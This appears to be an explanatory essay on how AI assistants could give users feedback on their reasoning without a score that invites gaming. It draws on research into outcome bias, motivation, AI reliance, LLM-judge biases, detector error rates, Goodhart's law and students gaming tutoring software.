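# Giving users feedback on their reasoning without creating a score to be gamed

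## What feedback on reasoning is, and why a score is risky

Feedback on reasoning addresses how a person reached a conclusion, including what evidence they weighed, which objections they looked for and how sure they became. Teachers and colleagues have long given it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now give it too, because many people think questions through in conversation with them, and some companies have begun to build such feedback into their products. It can help people think, but if it comes as a score, they may start trying to raise the score instead of reasoning better.

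Suppose a town council proposes to close the main street to cars. A resident tells an AI assistant that she is 80% sure the closure will reduce the shops' sales. The assistant cites a survey of shopkeepers on a street already closed to cars, most of whom reported no drop in sales. She replies that surveys can prove anything and goes on drafting her objection, still 80% sure.

### Good reasoning, being right and writing well

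Reasoning quality means how well a person weighs evidence, seeks objections and fits confidence to evidence, whether or not the conclusion is right. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, treats the right amount of search as a balance between the time and effort it takes and the chance that it will improve the answer. Searching is most worthwhile when the thinker is unsure, the matter is important and the search is likely to turn something up. Confidence should depend on how much thinking the person has done. By that standard, the resident has no duty to read everything on car-free streets, but she had a relevant survey in front of her, could have looked at it in a few minutes, and was only 80% confident, which left room for her to change her mind. Her fault was dismissing the survey without giving a reason that bears on it. Dismissing it would have been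 sound if she had said, for example, that the surveyed street lies in a city with an underground railway and hers does not.

She may still turn out to be right about the shops, but that would not make her reasoning sound. People often forget this when they judge others. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to participants, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. Participants rated decisions more favourably when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. If a designer has an assistant mark reasoning against the correct answer, the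 assistant will make the same error.

Good reasoning and accuracy go together over many judgements. In a set of estimation tasks, *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) found that people inclined to look for evidence against their own views collected more information before answering, and that those who collected more performed better. Collecting more helps only to the extent that the available information predicts the outcome, so one correct forecast about one street is weak evidence of how well someone thinks.

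Writing is easier to confuse with reasoning, because an assistant mostly has only text to judge by. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) examined students who discussed their essays with a chatbot designed to ask about weaknesses and leave the fixes to them. Essays improved where students discussed ideas and then made substantive revisions. Reflection alone did not guarantee that an insight would reach the page, so a student can think well and leave the essay unchanged. It is at least as easy to improve the text without thinking. The resident could have the assistant add a well-written paragraph beginning "Some surveys suggest otherwise" without considering the survey at all, and software that reads only the finished letter would rate her as open-minded.

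Belief revision is a change in what a person believes, or how confidently, in response to reasons or evidence. It is central to how psychologists measure open-mindedness. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) recommends a thirteen-item questionnaire in which seven items concern belief revision. One of the seven is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where agreement counts against the respondent. A person can revise a belief without reversing it. If the resident reads the survey and drops from 80% to 65%, she has revised her belief. If she stays at 80% because she finds that the survey covers a very different kind of street, she has not revised it, but her reasoning may be just as good. If she dropped to 65% to please the assistant, she would be changing her stated confidence without any reason or evidence to support the change.

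### One observation, four deliveries

Suppose the assistant's designers want to tell the resident that she dismissed the survey without engaging with it and that her confidence did not change. They could do it in any of these ways.

| Form | What the resident sees |
|---|---|
| Score | "Reasoning: 62 out of 100" |
| Badge withheld | "No Open Mind badge this time" |
| Specific comment | "You set the survey aside without saying what was wrong with it, and stayed at 80%." |
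| Question | "What would a survey have to show for you to move from 80%?" |

A score is any number, grade, level or rank that sums up a person's reasoning, and the badge is in effect a score with two values. The specific comment is descriptive feedback, which states what she did in this piece of reasoning without grading it. The question leaves the judgement to her. There is some evidence for asking questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* cites work in which people got better at spotting flawed statements when an AI system framed its feedback as questions instead of direct explanations, and other work in which AI-supplied opinions shifted users' own beliefs. The second finding matters for an issue like the main street, where the designers presumably shouldn't steer anyone's view.

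The resident cannot tell from "62 out of 100" whether she lost marks for the survey, the 80% or her spelling. She can find out only by changing things and watching the score. She might add a line saying she considered the evidence, or type 60% while still believing 80%. If the score rises, she has learned to game it, which means raising a measure without improving what it is meant to measure. Gaming is one cause of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A slower danger is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which her original wish to know what would happen to the shops gives way to wanting a score of 75.

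The other risk concerns her reasons for thinking at all. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or worthwhile in itself. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) describes the usual experimental test. The experimenter tells the participant the task is over, leaves them alone with it and some other activities, and records how long they spend on it unprompted.

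Cognitive evaluation theory, which Deci and Ryan set out in 1985, describes how feedback raises or lowers intrinsic motivation. Feedback that leaves people feeling competent can strengthen it, but only if they also feel that they are acting by their own choice. The theory calls feedback informational when a person feels it as help in judging her own work, and controlling when she feels it as pressure to behave in a set way. Controlling feedback tends to weaken her interest. "You set the survey aside without saying what was wrong with it" is informational to a resident who asked for a check on her argument, but controlling if she suspects that the assistant will keep objecting until she gives in. Ryan and Deci report that deadlines, directives, competitive pressure and expected rewards for performing a task all reduced intrinsic motivation.

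On this account, a number is not inherently controlling. A resident who asks how her argument would rate, glances at the answer and moves on may take it as information. But a score of 62 gives her little she can use to improve, and it can feel like a verdict even when nobody else is pressuring her. Ryan and Deci describe people who act to protect their self-esteem or avoid guilt, and who feel controlled by their own demands. A private score can create the same kind of pressure.

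Ryan and Deci restrict the theory to activities that the person already finds interesting, and many people would regard checking a survey of shopkeepers as a chore. For chores, they distinguish someone who complies to get a reward or escape a penalty from someone who does the dull work because she accepts that it matters. A resident who reads the survey because she cares whether the shops will suffer belongs in the second group, and feedback should avoid giving her a different reason to read it. Much of the supporting research took place in laboratories and classrooms, so applying it to an AI assistant's remarks is more a reasonable prediction than an established result.

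### Why AI products can give this feedback, and why people want it

A teacher who marks an essay sees the finished work, while an AI assistant receives the user's first hunch, the request for evidence and the reply to it, often within minutes. Researchers and companies already use this record. In an experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), learners saw comments between exercises on how much help they had been requesting from an AI assistant. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) studied how people work with Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

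In July 2026 the company went further and showed users such observations. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a beta dashboard that shows remarks, for example that a user often reworks email drafts in their own voice or delegates a task only after settling the strategy. It also occasionally shows a question, such as what the user would like to keep doing without help. These comments and questions are descriptive, but they concern how people use AI, not how well they argue. The company was apparently considering a scorecard too. A report reposted on longform.social described a prompt asking Claude to produce one on the user's "AI Fluency".

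Numbers are hard to keep out of this kind of feedback. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* reports that the dashboard counts a user's chats but launched without total time spent, which Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy said the product team "didn't want to maximise". The company plans to add that figure later. The article also cites TechCrunch's criticism that showing people everything Claude has done for them makes Claude feel indispensable. A company that gives users feedback on their thinking also has its own interests in what they do next.

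Demand for such tools comes partly from a worry that people who rely on AI think less. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines the extreme case, cognitive surrender, as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In its first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong. One group worked alone and got 45.8% right. The other could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and the rest wrongly but confidently. That group got 71.0% right on the puzzles where the assistant was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. The group with the assistant also averaged 77.0% confidence, against 65.3% for those working alone, although about half the assistant's answers were wrong.

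The rise in confidence is the finding most relevant to reasoning quality, because the evidence didn't justify it. The 80% figure measures how readily people defer to an assistant rigged to fail, so it doesn't show how often real assistants mislead their users. The pattern persisted in a later experiment in which Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

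Another worry is that people may do worse on their own after using an assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. The one on reading comprehension comes closest to everyday reasoning. Participants answered five questions with or without an AI assistant, then three more without help. On those last three, the group that had used the assistant answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. In a larger experiment on fractions, the gap in correct answers was smaller (71% compared with 77%), and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. Participants in the fractions experiment who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints, but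 they chose how to use it, so the difference may have another cause. All the sessions were short, and the tests followed immediately.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using data from an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are much harder to give to one. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on the word problems fell by 26.9% relative to the graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on such problems fell by about 25%, with a wide margin of error. The researchers inferred AI use from these patterns and did not observe it.

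None of this shows that AI makes people reason worse in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the research is at an early stage, and timing seems to matter a lot. In an essay experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that having AI from the start helped people who were short of time. Among people with enough time, those who got AI late in the task showed less bias towards their own side than those who never had it. Liu and colleagues doubt that changes to the interface will do much. They expect even an assistant that teaches by asking questions to help only slightly while users can easily get a complete answer instead.

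The people in Shaw and Nave's experiment accepted too much from an assistant, whereas the resident dismissed the one useful thing hers offered. Feedback that treated agreement with the assistant as good reasoning would push her towards accepting too much as well, but feedback that favoured independence would reward her for ignoring the survey.

### The designer's decisions

The designer first has to settle what to observe, since a transcript shows some habits of reasoning well and others hardly at all. The next step is to work out how people could game any measure built on those observations, before building one or deciding whether to use points, badges, streaks or counts. If the feedback is to be in words, the designer must work out how to phrase comments and questions about a single piece of reasoning, and how to encourage honest changes of mind without rewarding people for merely announcing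 them. Summaries over weeks or months need separate thought, because a pattern can come to be treated as a label. The designer must also consider who sees the feedback and what depends on it, since a remark that helps the resident in private could feel quite different if the council could read it. Finally, the designer must decide how to test whether people think better as a result, including when the assistant is not there.

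## Choosing what to observe in a user's reasoning

A transcript records only what a person typed, not everything she thought. For example, it can show that a resident received a survey and replied without addressing it, but not whether she already knew about the survey or why she distrusted it. It is therefore safest to observe specific acts in the text, such as whether the user responds to an objection. Ratings of a whole argument are less reliable, and a single conversation can't show what kind of thinker someone is. Designers who want to know a user's reasons or confidence usually do better to ask her than to guess.

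### What a conversation shows and hides

The most obvious thing to observe is the argument itself. *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, by Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, divides critical thinking into six subskills that a rater can look for in an essay: combining several sources, judging the strength of evidence, dealing with counterarguments, relying on facts more than opinions, drawing specific conclusions and avoiding fallacies. Some of these are easy to see in a conversation, such as whether the resident mentions the survey in her letter. It is harder to judge whether her conclusion follows from her evidence, because people leave steps unstated. "Surveys can prove anything" could be a dismissal, or a hurried way of pointing out that the shops that lost most had closed before anyone surveyed them.

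A feature may also be missing because the task didn't call for it. Raters working with Peczuh and colleagues scored 500 essays by American school students and found no counterargument in 46% of them. The researchers did not have the assignments, but some students appeared to have been asked only for an opinion. In 91% of the essays the student cited one source or none, so the raters could not tell whether those students could combine sources. A request to shorten a letter gives an assistant equally little evidence of how the user reasons. A designer can have the assistant steer the conversation to give the user occasion to show a skill. In *Toward Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, conversations steered by a language model produced significantly more evidence of the skill under study than unsteered ones. However, steering also makes the user's chat start to resemble a test.

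Designers also need to separate reasoning from a text's other qualities. Rival Technologies' *What is Thoughtfulness score?* describes a rating of survey answers that combines ten areas, each marked from 0 to 10. The areas include critical thinking and supporting evidence, but also clarity, emotional engagement and sounding natural. Because the rating combines them, a touching story about one shopkeeper could score higher than a dry but careful reading of the sales figures.

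Actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and revising that view when the evidence warrants it, is closer to what many designers care about. People report their general attitudes in questionnaires such as Stanovich and Toplak's, but a conversation shows only one episode, such as a resident dismissing one survey on one afternoon, perhaps with a deadline an hour away. Even a hundred conversations would cover only what she brings to the assistant, and she may use it for drafting and do her serious arguing with her neighbours. Claude's reflection dashboard, which comments on patterns across many chats, has the same limit.

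Behaviour towards the AI is the easiest thing to count, since requests for sources and challenges to answers appear in the text. But it mainly shows how someone treats the assistant, rather than how they reason. "Surveys can prove anything" appears to challenge the assistant's evidence, so a simple count of challenges would credit the resident for the weakest move she made.

Calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right, is attractive because it can be checked against an outside standard. To measure it, the assistant needs many forecasts with stated probabilities and outcomes that later become known. The resident has given a probability, and sales figures might settle her forecast a year after the closure, but one result is almost no evidence of calibration. Even ten results leave a lot to luck. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent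 forecasts at 80% will get six or fewer right about one time in eight. Many questions never resolve, such as whether the closure would be fair to people who can't walk far. Where forecasts do accumulate, some scoring methods reward honesty about changes of mind.

### Counting behaviours: the AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. It drew on a list of 24 behaviours that Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller had developed with the company as signs of safe and effective work with AI. The researchers could observe only 11 of these in a chat. The other 13, such as being honest with other people about AI's part in a piece of work, happen elsewhere, and Anthropic describes them as arguably among the most consequential.

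For each of the 11 behaviours, a separate classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4 marked every conversation "present" or "absent". A thorough challenge to Claude's logic and a passing "are you sure?" could therefore count the same. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* reports that users noticed missing context in 20.3% of the sampled conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and checked facts in 8.7%.

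In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response and moving on, which Anthropic calls iteration and refinement. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the rest, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the difference as 14.7 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that questioning appeared in about 17.9% of conversations with iteration and 3.2% of those without.

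A link between sending follow-up messages and questioning answers does not show that a product should urge people to send more follow-ups. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation, but also says it does not know whether one behaviour causes another. The two measures overlap almost by definition, because someone who questions an answer has not simply accepted it and moved on. Longer exchanges also give people more chances to question something. And a user with a difficult problem may do both because the problem calls for it, in which case prompting other users to send more messages would not improve their reasoning.

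The other 96.8% did not necessarily take Claude's answer on trust. Some will have known the subject well enough to see that the answer was right. Others will have looked it up in another window, asked a colleague, or wanted something that needed no scrutiny, such as a list of synonyms. Anthropic acknowledges that people may check claims in their heads without typing anything.

In conversations that produced code, documents or other finished work, users gave more direction at the start and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Perhaps the polished work made them less careful. Perhaps they ran the code to see whether it worked, or cared more about how a page looked than about facts. We can't tell from the chats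 which explanation is right, and a remark such as "You didn't check this program" would be false for everyone who ran it.

The classifiers could also be mistaken, and Anthropic gives no error rate for them. It reports that the results held steady across days of the week and six languages, but a classifier that made the same mistakes every time would also give steady results. The fact-checking classifier found checking in only 8.7% of conversations, so if it does better than guessing, it wrongly found checking in at most 8.7% of the conversations that had none. There is no similar limit on the share of real checks it missed, and those misses would lead an assistant to tell a careful user that she had been careless.

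### Rating an essay and testing a decision

Two tools from 2026 come closer to observing reasoning itself. One rates a finished argument against a rubric, and the other prompts a person for their reasons and tests those reasons against data.

Learning Commons' *Critical Thinking* documents an evaluator, first released in September 2026, for essays by students in grades 8 to 10 (roughly ages 13 to 16). Learning Commons, which publishes software for assessing student work, treats critical thinking as distinct from writing quality. The evaluator uses the model Claude Opus 5 to compare the essay with the assignment and source passages and rate five indicators: strength of evidence, synthesis of sources, counterarguments, facts over opinions, and conclusions. Each indicator gets one of five levels, from Not Evident to Extending, with an explanation and verbatim quotations so that a teacher can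 check the rating.

The overall rating is the median of the indicator ratings, so it can hide a weakness that the writer needs to know about. An essay rated Integrating, the second-highest level, on four indicators and Not Evident on counterarguments is still rated Integrating overall. Learning Commons recommends using the overall rating to study groups of essays, not to grade one student. For teaching, it directs users to the separate indicators and their quotations.

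Learning Commons' *Introduction* acknowledges that experts disagree about some of those indicators even after training together. It promises to report the level of agreement among experts, as a ceiling for the model, alongside the model's results. The evaluator's reference page gives no such figures, although Learning Commons said in an earlier version that cheaper models produced "lower and less stable agreement".

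The closest published numbers come from Peczuh and colleagues, whose rubric draws on the same family of skill descriptions, by the Carnegie Foundation and the testing organisation ETS. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Four trained people reached 0.57 to 1.00, depending on the subskill. They agreed least when rating how well students told facts from opinions, mainly because they lacked the sources the students had used. Learning Commons avoids this problem by supplying the sources. GPT-5, a leading model when the researchers ran the study, reached 0.49 overall with instructions alone and 0.54 with worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.61 after training on essays that people had already scored.

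That trained model also shows how a respectable accuracy figure can mislead. It matched the human raters about 78% of the time when judging the strength of evidence, yet its alpha was only 0.23. The human raters had given most students the same middling level, and the model had learned to assign that level to everybody. Its rating would have given the resident no information about how she handled the survey. Agreement fell slightly, to 0.59, when the model was asked to write a justification before its rating, so a fluent explanation is no evidence that the rating is right.

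Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built their framework around the person's own reasons, which it checks for three faults. An argument is incomplete if it leaves out information that matters, unreliable if some of its evidence doesn't support the conclusion, and in conflict if other evidence gives good reason for a different conclusion.

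In their study, people predicted from eight features whether a house had sold at a low, medium or high price. Each participant chose a price band, selected the features behind the choice and stated her confidence. A statistical model trained on past sales then estimated how likely her answer was, given only the features she had selected. To look for a gap in her argument, the system added one unused feature at a time and calculated the change:

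Change = P(her answer | her features + the new feature) − P(her answer | her features)

If the probability rose or fell by more than 4 percentage points, the system raised the feature with her. It also removed her chosen features one by one, and treated a feature as unreliable if the probability of her answer rose by more than 4 points without it. To find conflicting evidence, it searched for the features that best supported a different price band.

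In the researchers' illustration, someone is 76% confident that a house has a high price, based on its living area and good condition. The model estimates 67% from the same two facts and 78% when the three bedrooms are added. The system first asks how the bedrooms would change the person's own confidence, and only then shows the model's estimate and another taken directly from past sales. It never reveals which price band the model would choose.

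The researchers randomly assigned 402 people to use the critical-thinking system, receive plain AI recommendations, see evidence for and against each price, or work alone. When the model was wrong, the critical-thinking group's final answers matched its mistake 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the recommendation group. When the model was right, the critical-thinking group failed to match it 28% of the time, compared with 20%. Some of this is to be expected, because people who never see a prediction have less chance to copy it, right or wrong. The critical-thinking group's accuracy did not differ significantly from any other group's, whereas people given plain recommendations were significantly more accurate than those working alone. The critical-thinking group also reported more effort, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer said they would have preferred a plain recommendation.

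Tian and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of critical thinking rather than testing it directly. Users of the system were more likely than people working alone to say they had looked for evidence against their own view, but the system had just been showing them such evidence. The researchers also found no significant effect on how well people did afterwards without help.

The statistical test works because house prices come with a fixed list of features and thousands of known outcomes. No such data exists for the main street, so an assistant has to rely on a language model's reading of the argument, as the Learning Commons evaluator does. The assistant can still ask for reasons and confidence before commenting. If it asked the resident which facts her 80% was based on, it would not have to infer them from a half-written letter.

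### How reliably language models rate arguments

Most of the evidence comes from essay marking, where the mark covers more than reasoning. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 AI raters from four providers on 2,377 essays. Their scores had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation. The raters varied far more in severity. The harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and switching between versions of a model changed scores by up to 133 points. On a 100-point scale, a user's score could change by about 13 points after a software update, even if the user had done nothing differently.

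Models are especially poor at recognising very good and very bad work. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), essays that human raters scored 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays they scored 1 received 2.15. The direction of error also varies between studies, so a designer can't rely on a fixed correction. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models generally marked below humans, while the research described in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) found the opposite.

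Findings are mixed on how much length sways language models when they rate writing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers, even when they are less clear or accurate, among the known biases of language models as judges. In student essays, however, length seems to sway human raters more. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* reports a correlation of 0.73 between length and human scores, compared with a median of 0.42 for the models. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found a similar gap in one collection of essays, but in another the model was somewhat more sensitive to length than people were. A designer can test a particular product by padding an argument with empty sentences and seeing whether its rating rises.

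Style is a more serious problem for chats, which people often type quickly and sometimes in a second language. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two openly available models consistently marked down essays with informal language or non-native phrasing. The models showed much less of this bias on mathematics and programming, where wording doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

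Some biases lead AI judges to penalise good reasoning or reward bad reasoning. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites work in which AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty. If the resident wrote "I may be wrong about the shops", such a judge might penalise her for matching her confidence to her evidence. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges giving undue weight to phrases such as "studies show", and overlooking fallacies when the conclusion is correct. Baron and Hershey found a similar outcome bias to the latter in people.

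A judge's view also shifts with what it has just read and who it believes wrote it. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found that models moved towards whichever political argument appeared in the prompt. An assistant that has spent an hour helping the resident draft her objection may well rate it too kindly, although Kaur did not test this. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* suggests running such evaluations twice, with and without the source. For feedback on reasoning, it would be simpler to withhold the user's name, nationality and job from the model doing the rating.

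Newer models probably no longer have some of these faults. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models could judge an argument's logic when it clashed with intuition. On average they were 10.8 percentage points less accurate in those cases, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, the gap was only 1.4 points. Formal logic is easier to judge than an argument's strength, though. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave several now-dated models political arguments of known strength, and most could not consistently tell strong from weak.

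Human judgement isn't a firm standard to train towards either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two legal experts chose which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when they would be expected to agree on 90 by choosing at random.

Models do better on narrower tasks. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* gave a model a list of valid arguments and asked only which of them each answer contained. On a sample of AI-written answers, the model and human graders agreed on 95.5% of these yes-or-no decisions, though real chats are messier than AI-written prose. Comparing two arguments also seems easier than scoring one. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the best model matched human performance when it ranked arguments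 by comparing them. An assistant might therefore be reasonably good at noticing that the resident's second draft answers the survey and her first didn't, but have no sound basis for giving either draft a score of 62.

### What a detector that is right 90% of the time gets wrong

Suppose the designers choose to observe only whether the user ignored a strong objection. Their detector is right 90% of the time, both when the user ignored one and when the user didn't. They run it on 1,000 conversations, and in 200 of these the user ignored a strong objection.

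The detector correctly flags 180 of the 200 conversations that have the fault. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 800, which is 80. So 80 of its 260 flags, or 31%, are wrong, though a designer who hears "90% accurate" may expect only one comment in ten to be unfair. The share is this high because four times as many conversations lack the fault as have it.

The result depends heavily on both the detector and how common the fault is:

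| Conversations with the fault, per 1,000 | Detector right | Flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 230 | 40 (17%) |
| 200 | 90% | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 200 | 80% | 320 | 160 (50%) |
| 50 | 90% | 140 | 95 (68%) |

90% may be too optimistic for a judgement as hard to pin down as whether an objection was strong. The assistant has also often raised the objection itself, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists favouring their own output as a known bias of AI judges.

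Asking a second model to confirm each flag helps less when both models tend to make the same mistakes. If two equally good detectors made their mistakes independently, both would flag only 170 conversations, and 8 of those flags, about 5%, would be wrong. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the second would remove none of the 80 wrong flags. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

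A stricter threshold is more promising. Suppose the designers adjust the detector so that it catches only 120 of the 200 real cases but wrongly flags just 2% of the rest. It then produces 136 flags, of which 16, or 12%, are wrong. It also misses 80 real cases instead of 20. This is probably a good tradeoff for voluntary feedback. A user who hears nothing is no worse off than before, but a user who is told she ignored an objection she carefully answered has good reason to stop listening.

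Even then, the assistant should be only as definite as the text allows. It can say that the resident's draft doesn't mention the survey, because she can check the draft. It has no grounds for calling her closed-minded, and even saying that she ignored the survey would be an inference about her thinking. Since 12% of such flags are wrong even at the stricter threshold, the assistant should ask whether she has a reason for setting the survey aside.

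## How people game a measure of reasoning

A detector's error rates hold only while people write as they did when the designers measured those rates. Once users can see a score, some will write differently. For example, the resident might add a line about the other side only to raise her score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart first stated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he expected statistical patterns to collapse once someone used them for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is broader. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal.

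Regressional Goodhart arises even when nobody games the score. A score equals quality plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects lucky errors. With reasoning, some of the luck lies in the topic, since it is easier to weigh the evidence on which of two buses is faster than on what a street closure would do to shops. A product that displays its top-scoring arguments as models for others will partly be choosing easy topics. The effect can be large. In Sunkavalli's comparison, the AI essay raters' scores correlated at roughly 0.5 with human scores. At that level, essays two standard deviations above average on the AI's scale would typically be only about one above average on the human scale. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that the original law was about this effect. Either way, the designer has to allow for it, and rules against gaming won't prevent it.

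Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Hedging could fail as a measure in the same way. In ordinary letters, an occasional "I may be wrong about this" may well come from someone who has thought about how sure she is. But if hedges earn points, users will hedge every sentence, and readers will be unable to tell which claims the writer doubts.

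In causal Goodhart, a measure is correlated with the goal, but the correlation breaks when someone raises the measure directly. The link Anthropic found between follow-up messages and questioning may be an example. If so, giving users points for follow-ups would lead them to send more messages like "Can you expand on that?" without scrutinizing the answers any more closely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

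Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from the designer's. A user who wants a high score can paste the same stock counterargument into every letter, or bring the assistant only questions that are easy to argue well. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to kill. In these cases the incentive itself creates the conflict, which the paper expresses as a sum:

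Person's new goal = person's original goal + the measure

The resident opened the assistant to write a letter, and she had no interest in a reasoning score until the product showed her one.

The harm from gaming a score depends partly on how wrong the score can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Trying to raise a score that is always slightly off mostly wastes effort, but if a score is usually accurate and a few tricks earn full marks without good reasoning, people who try hard to raise it will eventually find those tricks.

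### A small model of effort

Suppose a user has 10 units of effort to divide between real reasoning and display, which is anything that makes a text look well reasoned without improving the reasoning. Each unit of display adds three points to the user's score, while each unit of real reasoning adds one, because typing "on the other hand" takes less effort than reading a survey.

Score = r + 3s

Quality = r

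The user cares about both. If quality has a weight of 1 and the score has a weight of k, the total value to her is:

r + k(r + 3s) = (k + 1)r + 3ks

Each unit of real reasoning is therefore worth k + 1 to her, and each unit of display is worth 3k. Display is worth more when k exceeds 0.5.

| Weight on score (k) | Value of a unit of reasoning | Value of a unit of display | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
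| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 30 |

At k = 0.6, the user still cares more about quality than about her score, yet she puts all her effort into display and none into reasoning. Her score triples, so a company that looked only at the scores would think its feature was a great success.

Designers can change this in two ways. They can lower the stakes, which reduces k, or make the measure harder to fake. A score that only the resident sees will matter less to her than one the council reads alongside her letter. If display earns m points per unit instead of 3, it is the better choice for her only when k is greater than 1/(m − 1). With m = 2, she would have to care more about the score than about quality to choose display. With m = 1 or less, display is never the better choice, however high the stakes. With m = 5, display is better once k passes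 0.25, so a measure that is easy to fake is risky even when little depends on it.

The switch from all reasoning to all display is sudden because the formula is linear. In practice, a first stock counterargument probably raises a score more than a fifth one does. If display adds 6√s to the score instead of 3s, the user's best choice is to put (3k/(k + 1))² units into it, which is 1 unit at k = 0.5, 2.25 at k = 1 and 4 at k = 2. Any weight on the score, however small, then leads to some display, and a larger weight leads to more.

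### Students who game their tutors

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 learn to draw scatterplots with tutoring software. The software gave hints on request and would eventually give the answer. Some students kept asking for hints until they got the answer, or typed 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepted a number. The researchers called this gaming the system. They distinguished it from cheating because it exploits loopholes without breaking any rule.

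The researchers made 563 observations of 20 seconds each, watching students in a fixed order so that they would not favor the most interesting ones. They saw 24% of the students gaming at least once, although gaming took up only 3% of class time. The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on the final test, while the 53 they never saw gaming averaged 78%.

Much of that gap existed beforehand, since the eight had averaged 8% on the initial test and the others 49%. The 24 students who started about as low and never gamed are a fairer comparison, and they reached 68%. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and an observational study can't show that gaming caused it.

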